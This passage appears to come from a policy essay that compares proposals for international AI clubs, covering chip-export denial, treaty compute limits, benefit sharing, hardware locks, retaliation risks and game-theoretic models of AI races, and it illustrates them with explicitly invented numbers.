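They answer the risk of retaliation mostly with legal arguments. They cite trade law's exceptions for protecting life or health and for actions a government considers necessary for its essential security interests. But a trade restriction can be legal and still provoke retaliation. The enforcement condition would help a little, because a member under pressure could not make an exception for one outsider without losing its other markets. An outsider could still threaten countries before they joined, as the United States did with supporters of the shipping charge.

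### Two designs based on chips

Some proposals rely mainly on denying chips to non-members. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that members regulate their most capable AI systems to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep outsiders from undermining either commitment. Each country's own laws would govern models without dangerous capabilities.

An intergovernmental organization would publish the safety standards, and members would write them into national law. To check compliance, the organization's experts would carry out inspections, members would assess one another, and powerful members would use their intelligence agencies. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. The ozone treaty, by contrast, was lenient with members that missed their targets.

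Members would deny outsiders advanced chips and possibly large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. O'Keefe notes that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. He warns that China would seriously weaken the plan if it built its own chip industry and remained outside, but he doesn't discuss how an excluded country might retaliate.

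Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ties chip exports to safety more directly. The IAEA is the UN's nuclear inspection agency, and the NPT is the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. NPT members may not export nuclear material to countries that do not accept the IAEA's safeguards. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply the same rule to large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. A new International AI Agency would set the safeguards and help judge which countries met them.

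To join, a country would have to regulate large training runs and keep track of its chips. In return it could buy as many advanced chips as it wanted. The penalty for non-members would be narrow, since these chips make up only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield expects it to work because the chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a company has to keep buying them to compete. Many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

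Belfield also gives chip-producing countries a reason to enforce the agreement even if doing so brings in no new members. If they regulate AI and another country does not, developers could move there, much as steelmaking can move to a country without a carbon price. Belfield calls such a country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Refusing it chips would protect the members' companies and reduce the risk of a dangerous system being built there.

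He acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and might look as unfair as the NPT, which lets some countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to others. It might also antagonize China. He replies that American export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while his agreement would let it buy them if inspectors could verify its assurances. This is also the closest he comes to addressing retaliation, since an excluded country could still join.

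That reply has weakened since 2024, because the United States will now consider selling China chips up to about the H200's level with no safety condition. Belfield's agreement would add a condition for those chips, though China would still have something to gain on the more powerful chips that Washington normally refuses to sell. But Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, and the option to join means little to China if the members don't intend to admit it.

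### An agreement to halt superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition with China as a founder. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. Their draft treaty would stop progress toward such AI, potentially for decades.

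Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Members would also have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing.

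Sixteen H100s running in a low-precision 8-bit format at half their maximum speed would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. But better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. If that continued for four years, a result that once took two years on those chips would take about nine days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Such research by outsiders would be a problem even if they had few chips, because anyone who obtained it could do more with an unmonitored cluster.

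A technical body would coordinate inspections under a council that would at first consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto. Article VI of the draft sets the rules for selling chips.

| What is sold | Between members | To outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, but tracked | Normally refused |
| Machines for making AI chips | Requires the whole council's approval | Normally refused |
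| Other advanced chips | Unrestricted | Only with authorization |

The last row could matter most to an ordinary economy. The draft counts any chip made with a 28-nanometer process or better as advanced, which includes many chips in phones and computers. If the coalition refused authorization often, outsiders would lose access to many of the chips used in everyday devices as well as those used for AI.

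The stricter rule for machines is meant to stop a country from joining, building a chip industry and then leaving. AI chips are useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer, according to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for such a treaty.

Members mainly gain permission to own and use AI chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues also mention security and access to AI infrastructure. But much of the benefit of joining is avoiding penalties. If an outsider seemed to be developing superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centers.

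Members would promise not to treat such actions as provocations or retaliate for them. Outsiders would have made no such promise, and Nordhaus's proposed changes to trade law have the same gap. The stronger answer to the risk of retaliation is that the United States and China, which could do the most damage by retaliating, would both be members. Scher and colleagues expect such a coalition to attract nearly every other country.

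They justify military action as self-defense, even before an attack has happened, which is contested in international law. If the threat of force were unlawful, a country that joined because of it could argue that its membership was void under the Vienna Convention.

To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked afterward if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would prevent an easy exit like Canada's from Kyoto, but they might also discourage governments from joining. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they sketch smaller steps that could come first, such as a joint American and Chinese declaration.

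### Amodei's coalition of democracies

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that governments are moving far too slowly for a technology that advances this fast. According to a critique from the Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organization, the essay proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips and semiconductor technology with trusted partners, and restrict adversaries' access to both. At home, frontier models would need independent testing before release, as aircraft do.

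Anthropic regards China as the main adversary. In a paper describing two scenarios for 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate on the company's behalf, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

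Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies anywhere in the world from using its models if they are majority-owned by entities based in restricted regions such as China, according to Chhabra. The ban costs Anthropic some sales, though restrictions on chips also hold back its Chinese competitors.

The coalition would give democracies a reason to adopt common rules, since members would share chips. China would have much less reason to adopt them, because access depends on being a trusted partner, and better safety testing wouldn't necessarily get it any chips. Many other governments would fall somewhere between partner and adversary, and their incentives would depend on which of them the coalition accepted as partners.

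Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a narrower version, a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies, certainly including Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Retaliation is a serious problem for any of these coalitions, because China has already responded to American chip controls by restricting rare earth exports. Sharing technology among members would reduce their dependence on Chinese supplies only if they also built mines and refineries.

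### Deciding for people outside the club

The Toda Peace Institute's main objection is that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but leaves universal participation for later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, has 191 members. A coalition of democracies would set rules for a technology whose failures could harm everyone, including people whose governments had no say. If members decided that a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe was acceptable, outsiders would run the same risk with less access to the benefits.

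Trager and colleagues raise a similar concern about clubs. They say a small group of aligned countries could set standards faster and share sensitive information more freely, but other countries would see those standards as less legitimate and be less likely to follow them. As a compromise, they propose a minimum standard for the whole world, with stricter rules inside a club.

One reply to the objection is that outsiders already have no say. A government that lets its companies train powerful models without any agreement imposes a risk on the rest of the world. If a club made those models safer, outsiders would benefit even without a vote, just as most outsiders gain from a climate club in Nordhaus's model. This is a good defense of rules that restrain the members, but a much weaker defense of denying chips to outsiders so that the members can stay ahead.

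Another reply is to keep membership open. O'Keefe would admit most countries willing to follow the rules, though he does not settle whether members must be democracies. Trager and colleagues would give countries without advanced AI some seats on the organization's board and reserve others for the leading AI states, which might otherwise refuse to take part. The IAEA similarly reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

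Joining doesn't always bring much influence, however. Under the superintelligence agreement, amendments would take effect once the council approved them, so the United States and China could change every other member's obligations. A country that disagreed could leave only by giving up its large AI clusters. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly, and allow for adding members. But a small country could reasonably wonder how much it would gain by joining.

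### Sharing the benefits

O'Keefe relies on benefit sharing to make membership attractive. The countries that gain most from AI would have to help the others, especially in the Global South. They could subsidize access to models, adapt them to local needs, reserve computing power for poorer members, train officials and engineers, or pay cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to decide what kind of help would persuade them to join, and to take part in writing the whole agreement from the beginning.

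The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund helped bring in India and China, but O'Keefe notes that some countries in the Global South think the IAEA's nuclear benefit-sharing programs have fallen short of their promises. An AI club would also have to compete with Chinese technology offered on easier terms.

The money would compensate a country both for the cost of regulating AI and for the opportunities it gave up by following the rules. A country with no advanced AI industry gives up little today, so modest benefits might be enough. A country that hopes to build its own leading models would want much more.

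Generous benefits create a risk that a country could join, receive chips and model weights, and then leave with both. O'Keefe thinks the plan might depend on finding benefits that are useful to recipients but that they can't keep if they defect.

### What members can take back

Governments can restrict some parts of AI without restricting others. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a person can support controls on chips but oppose controls on software. The choice of what to restrict also affects what a club can do if a member breaks the rules.

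| Benefit | Can members withdraw it? |
|---|---|
| Access to members' markets | Yes, for future sales |
| Cloud computing | Yes, by closing the account |
| Use of a model on its developer's computers | Yes, by closing the account |
| AI chips | Future sales only, unless the chips need renewed permission to run |
| Chipmaking machines | Future sales only, and existing machines may produce chips for years |
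| Model weights | No, once someone has a copy |

Cloud computing is probably the most practical way to share computing power with a country that members don't fully trust. The country can use the chips while they stay in a member's data center, but it may keep what it produces with them. If it has trained a model and downloaded the weights, closing its account only prevents it from training another.

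The superintelligence agreement would let outsiders rent monitored chips in member countries, at least at first. Scher and colleagues say members could later ban these rentals, as well as outsiders' use of AI models through the developers' services. They accept that nobody can take back the weights of powerful models that developers have already released, so their draft limits how much further training anyone may do on those models.

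Chips could become easier to withdraw if each had a small processor that needed a regularly renewed digital certificate, as Belfield describes. If another government stopped renewing the certificate, the chip would slow down or stop working. Scher and colleagues expect that a version that could resist tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones could be ready within months.

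These locks would make chips safer to give away but less valuable to recipients, because a hospital system or power company that relied on the chips could lose service in a dispute that had nothing to do with AI. Recipients would therefore want firm rules about when members could turn the chips off. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could each hold a switch for the other's chips, which would at least make the dependence mutual.

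### If middle powers ran the club

Most of these plans put the United States at the center, but other countries have some of the same tools. According to Belfield, the Secure Chips Agreement would need the cooperation of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The last four could in principle refuse to supply chips or chipmaking machines until the leading AI states accepted safety rules. This would be very risky, because their chip companies depend on American customers and technology, and most of the four also depend on American military protection. O'Keefe suggests a milder approach, in which allies that jointly enforce chip controls adopt formal procedures to restrain their most powerful members.

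The import ban would suit middle powers better, because members would need customers rather than chip factories. The European Union has already used access to its market to change foreign companies' behavior. Trager and colleagues note that its privacy law influenced company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. A group that included the EU, Japan and Britain could refuse to buy AI services from any country without certified safety rules, including the United States.

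An American company can follow European privacy law by itself, but it can't get the United States certified. Middle powers could certify companies instead, which would let careful developers keep their customers but put less pressure on the governments of the leading AI states to regulate other developers.

Nordhaus's approach can illustrate the difficulty such a group would face. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety rules would cost a leading AI state $50 billion a year and reduce its own expected losses from AI accidents by $20 billion. Without a penalty, it would refuse the rules because accepting them would leave it $30 billion worse off. If refusing cost it $40 billion in sales to the group, accepting would leave it $10 billion better off than refusing.

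Suppose the country could instead threaten the group with tariffs, at a cost to itself of $5 billion. If the threat worked, the country would keep the $40 billion in sales without accepting the rules, leaving it $35 billion better off than if it simply stayed out. If the threat failed, the country would lose the $5 billion. Threatening would be the better choice if the chance of success were above about 38 percent. After the airline and shipping disputes, a US government might well think its chances were higher.

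## What decides whether outsiders join, and whether AI meets the conditions

Whether an outsider joins depends on what it would lose by staying out, how burdensome compliance would be, and how much it could hurt the members by retaliating. The decision also depends on the outsider's best alternative to joining, called its outside option, which includes any substitute for what members withhold.

| Case | What members withhold | Cost to members of withholding it | Cost of complying | Outsiders' power to retaliate | Outside option | Result |
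|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | CFCs, and trade in products containing them | Low, since the ban protected their own producers | Low, and a fund helped poorer countries | Low for most | Poor without CFC factories, and worse as others joined | Every country joined |
| G7 Climate Club | Nothing | None | Low | Not tested | Almost as good as joining | 47 members, little sign of deeper cuts |
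| EU carbon border charge | Charge-free entry for some carbon-intensive goods | Low so far | High if a country must price carbon across whole industries | High for China and the US | Good: sell elsewhere, or send Europe the cleanest goods | New but weak carbon markets, no retaliation yet |
| EU charge on airlines | Use of EU airports without permits | Low until China held up Airbus orders | A few euros per ticket | High | Poor | EU exempted long flights |
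| Shipping charge | Certificates that ships need for insurance and loans | Low until the US threatened supporters | Modest at first, then rising | High for the US | Poor, so opponents blocked the rule | Not adopted by December 2026 |
| US chip controls on China | Advanced chips and the machines to make them | Billions of dollars in lost sales | No safety rule to comply with | High, through rare earths | Improving, as China makes more chips | No safety commitment, controls partly loosened |

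The ozone treaty is the only clear success, and almost every condition favored it. Complying with the airline charge was also cheap, and airlines couldn't serve Europe without using European airports. But the EU gave in after China targeted a European company. Retaliation therefore looks like the most likely reason for an otherwise effective penalty to fail.

Retaliation doesn't always succeed. The main American chip controls survived China's limits on rare earths, presumably because Washington cared more about the controls than the EU did about its charge on long flights. The powerful countries that fought the airline charge have so far not penalized the EU for its border charge, perhaps because it rises slowly or because nobody has paid it yet.

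Six cases aren't enough to settle which explanation is right. Even if members' costs, compliance costs, retaliation and outside options were each simply good or bad for the club, they could combine in 16 ways. All four were favorable in the one success, so we can't tell from it which were necessary. The cases also aren't independent, since the EU had already been through the airline dispute when it designed its border charge. And governments that gave up on a club because they feared retaliation left no case to study.

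### An AI club and the four conditions

Nordhaus's four conditions for a club were something to share, a net benefit for each member, a cheap way to penalize outsiders, and stability.

Members of an AI club would share protection from AI disasters, which could spread across borders. A country that prevents such a disaster protects everybody, including countries that follow no rules.

It is less certain that every member of an AI agreement would gain after meeting its obligations, including inspections and some limits on AI development. The think tank Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home. It also argues that China can't accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. By contrast, the ozone treaty's founders did not have to be threatened into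 joining.

Some AI companies have become more willing to accept limits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI firms backed slowing the development of the most capable models. Smaller countries may be the easiest to attract. According to Chatham House, many of them care more about access to AI infrastructure than about writing their own rules, and a club could offer that access.

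It is harder to penalize outsiders cheaply with a chip ban than with a tariff, because a ban raises no revenue and the seller loses a customer. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter of 2026, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). A 2024 New York Fed study, quoted by Asia Society, found that export controls "impose significant costs" on the firms whose technology they are meant to protect. Lost sales also leave chip companies with less money for research, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.

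A ban on selling chips to outsiders costs less while chips are scarce, because chipmakers can sell to other buyers instead. AI companies with unregulated rivals abroad might even support the ban. But chipmakers would still lose from it, and they are large companies with a record of successful lobbying.

Stability may be the hardest condition to meet. A country that supplies chips could earn more by selling to outsiders, and a country that had received chips or model weights could leave and keep them. Once factories in a country that had joined the ozone agreement had switched to cheap substitutes, the country had little to gain by switching back. An AI developer that stopped following safety rules, by contrast, might gain a lot, especially if its rivals still followed them.

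### What denial does to a country that never joins

A tariff hardly changes the emissions of an outsider that chooses to pay it, but denying an outsider chips can limit the AI it builds even if it never agrees to any rules.

The best evidence concerns chipmaking machines. Without the controls, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first top-end machine from ASML in 2019 and probably many more since, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). SMIC might have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. Instead, Huawei was expected to produce only about a fifth as many AI chips in 2025 as China had legally imported from Nvidia in 2024.

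The controls had much less effect on the quality of Chinese models, though they may have limited how many people could use those models. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access for outside developers, presumably because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand.

An AI club could therefore achieve something even if it persuaded no outsiders to join, because its members could still hold them back by refusing them chips. This is an advantage over a climate club, but it also gives members less reason to offer outsiders fair terms for joining.

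Denying chips to an outsider also gives it a reason to build its own supply. By July 2026 Chinese companies had over half of China's AI chip market, although Nvidia's chips still led for training the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) compares this to China's treatment of foreign payment cards. China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years, and accepted worse service, while its own network caught up. Chinese officials also learned from the American decision to restrict the H20 chip in 2025 that Washington could withdraw any chip their companies came to rely on.

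Brookings concluded in June that American companies had no share of the Chinese market and no prospect of regaining their old position. The first claim became outdated when Nvidia made $2.4 billion of sales there later that year. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips and left Chinese data centers out of its next forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that this raised doubts about the licensing arrangement between Washington and Beijing.

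An exporter facing a climate tariff can look for other customers, but it can't replace the American or European market. Chips are easier to replace, given enough time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run, and that the performance gap they create probably won't last. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), the debate has moved from whether chip controls can contain China to how long they can delay it.

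A club would gain more time if it withheld chipmaking machines as well as chips. CSIS notes that chips are small and easy to hide, while the machines are heavy, come in small lots, and are hard to install and maintain.

### An outsider that can wait

Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to the club's chips is worth 10 units a year to an outsider, and that it would lose 3 units a year for ten years, or 30 in total, by complying with the safety rules. If it stays out, it loses 10 units for each year it needs to develop equally good chips, so it joins if that would take more than three years. An outsider that needs two years would lose 20 units and stays out, while one that needs five years would lose 50 and joins.

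Retaliation can reverse the second result. Suppose members lose 3 units a year in sales while they withhold chips, and will tolerate total losses of at most 16. They can keep up the ban for five years, losing 15 in total. If the outsider responds by cutting off a mineral that members need, members lose another 5 units a year and the outsider loses 2. Members now lose 8 units a year, so they reach their limit after two years and restore access without conditions.

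| Units (invented) | Substitutes after 2 years | Substitutes after 5 years | Substitutes after 5 years, with retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access lost by staying out | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Cost of retaliating | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total cost of staying out** | **20** | **50** | **24** |
| Cost of complying | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Better choice** | **Stay out** | **Join** | **Stay out and retaliate** |

The outsider now stays out even though its own chips are five years away, because it only has to wait until the members give up. Members could respond by stockpiling the mineral or finding another source. If that cut their losses from retaliation to 2 units a year, they could hold out for just over three years. The outsider would then lose more than 38 units by retaliating, so it would do better to join.

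The calculation also assumes that a country that joins will stay for ten years. If it could leave as soon as it had substitutes, it would join even in the two-year case, giving up 6 units to keep access worth 20. Members would then get two years of compliance instead of ten. Reliable access to foreign chips might delay the substitutes by reducing the country's incentive to make its own, but American policy since 2022 has given China little reason to expect reliable access.

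### When one outsider is enough

Nordhaus left catastrophic thresholds out of his model, but he described how one might affect a climate agreement. Suppose damage became unlimited once emissions passed a certain quantity. Countries could divide the cuts needed to stay below that quantity in many ways. If they were cutting just enough, a country that left would bring disaster on itself and everyone else, so none would leave alone. But several countries could still enter and leave together, so the agreement might not be stable.

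AI may have a harsher kind of threshold. Emissions add up, so members of a climate club can make up for an outsider by cutting more themselves. Members of an AI club can't cancel out a dangerous system built elsewhere by being more careful at home, although they can prepare defenses against it.

Suppose ten countries each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a global AI catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is about 18 percent. If nine join a club that cuts their risk to 0.2 percent each, the total falls to just under 4 percent, and more than half of that comes from the one outsider. That is still a large improvement, but if nearly all the risk comes from one country with the most advanced AI, a club of the other nine barely reduces it.

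The number of members is therefore a poor measure of an AI club's success. Nordhaus's club can bring large gains with two regions outside it, but an AI club might fail if even one stayed out. This helps explain why some proposals go beyond trade penalties to sabotage and military force, which have their own dangers.

The outsider would suffer from the catastrophe too. If its government believed this, it would have its own reason to be careful, and it might need reassurance about its rivals more than a penalty.

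### Free-riding, a race, or a stag hunt

Nordhaus assumes that countries will free-ride, so his club's penalty has to at least match what a country would save by staying out. An AI club could work the same way if governments wanted safe AI but hoped others would pay for it.

Governments may care more about being ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents this with a simple formula:

*security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability*

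The number ψ measures how much a country minds its rival's progress. Suppose ψ is 0.8. If only one country gives up a unit of capability, it loses one unit of security. If both give up a unit, each loses only 0.2, and the slowdown is worthwhile if it makes each country safer by more than 0.2. But each would still gain by secretly continuing to build capability.

In such a race, members have a motive to deny chips to an outsider even if it costs them sales, because every unit of capability the outsider loses adds 0.8 to a member's security. This makes their threat to withhold chips believable, just as revenue makes the threat of a small tariff believable in Nordhaus's model. But members would also gain by withholding chips from an outsider that had accepted every rule, so the outsider might well doubt their promise of access in return for compliance.

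Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that competition between the United States and China looks more like a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter does best by joining the others if he is sure they will cooperate, and otherwise goes after a rabbit. The stag here would be preventing dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation based on an exaggerated threat, and gaining from commercial cooperation.

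Part of their argument for calling AI a stag hunt is weak. They point out that a company can exclude users from a model, and that one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Those are the usual features of a club good, such as a subscription television channel, and they don't determine whether a country would cooperate if it trusted its rival to do the same. That depends on what the country could gain by racing ahead after its rival had stopped.

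*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models whether states would pause or race toward superintelligence, which depends on how bad governments think a loss of control would be. Two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version with equally capable states, winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. Unless there is a catastrophe, a state that races alone always wins, and if both race or both pause, each wins half the time.

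| A state's expected payoff | Catastrophe costs 1: rival pauses | Catastrophe costs 1: rival races | Catastrophe costs 4: rival pauses | Catastrophe costs 4: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.50 | −0.60 |
| Race | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.18 |

If a catastrophe would do only as much harm as winning is worth, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off pausing together. This is a free-riding problem. If the harm would be four times the value of winning, the same technology produces a stag hunt, in which each state would rather pause as long as it is sure that the other will. In this example, the change happens when the harm is about 2.3 times the value of winning.

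With the lower cost, a penalty on racing must exceed 0.20 to keep a state from racing when its rival has paused. With the higher cost, no penalty is needed if the state trusts its rival to pause. In both cases, a penalty above about 0.43 would make pausing the better choice even if the rival raced.

Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it. This matters because denial is meant to leave an outsider behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that falling behind leads to less careful development. An outsider that lost access to chips might therefore build less but take more risks with what it built.

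In the same experiment, two players who always choose safety earn an expected 59 points each. Two who never choose it earn 68 each, before accounting for the chance that accumulated risk wipes out their winnings. Safety is the better joint choice only if that chance is above about 13 percent. Below that, the players have no shared interest in slowing down, and a club that made them do so would leave them all worse off.

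The blogger act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, doubts that AI will become a stag hunt on its own. Climate damage accumulates visibly, and countries can respond to one another over decades. A lead in AI is largely invisible and could be permanent, so governments will still be tempted to race unless they come to expect that racing would make them lose control of what they build.

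Governments may not all be in the same race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the US–China race began as a largely Western story, and that the real competition is among American companies. As evidence against this, Roussel and colleagues mention a plan by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba to work toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

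A single game may not describe every part of an AI agreement. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats races for capability as free-riding problems and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A club could reasonably treat the two differently as well, sharing safety methods with outsiders and reserving penalties for countries that exceed a limit on training.

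### Checking whether members comply

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can race or slow down while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both firms race if the risk is low and slow down out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. Slowing down is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

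Hidden violations are a bigger problem for AI than for most of the earlier cases. A carbon price is a public law, but AI training happens inside data centers and produces no signal like the seismic waves from a nuclear test.

The earlier sum also shows how likely detection must be to deter cheating. Suppose a member that secretly breaks the rules saves the 3 units a year that compliance costs, but loses access to chips if caught. If substitutes are five years away, being caught costs 50 units, so a yearly chance of detection just above 6 percent is enough. If substitutes are two years away, the chance must be above 15 percent. If cheating also brings a lead in AI worth 7 units a year, the required chances rise to 20 and 50 percent. Better inspections can therefore make up for a shrinking penalty only up to a point.

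Governments can't yet count on such inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chip controls assume somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments through third countries, and stop buyers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes argues that unless users have a monitored alternative, such as subsidized cloud computing, restrictions push them toward suppliers that are harder to watch.

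China still objects to opening its models and training methods. Inspectors might get around this by counting chips and measuring how heavily data centers use them, without looking at the models. They could then catch a large secret training run, but they couldn't tell whether a model that a member had trained openly was safe.
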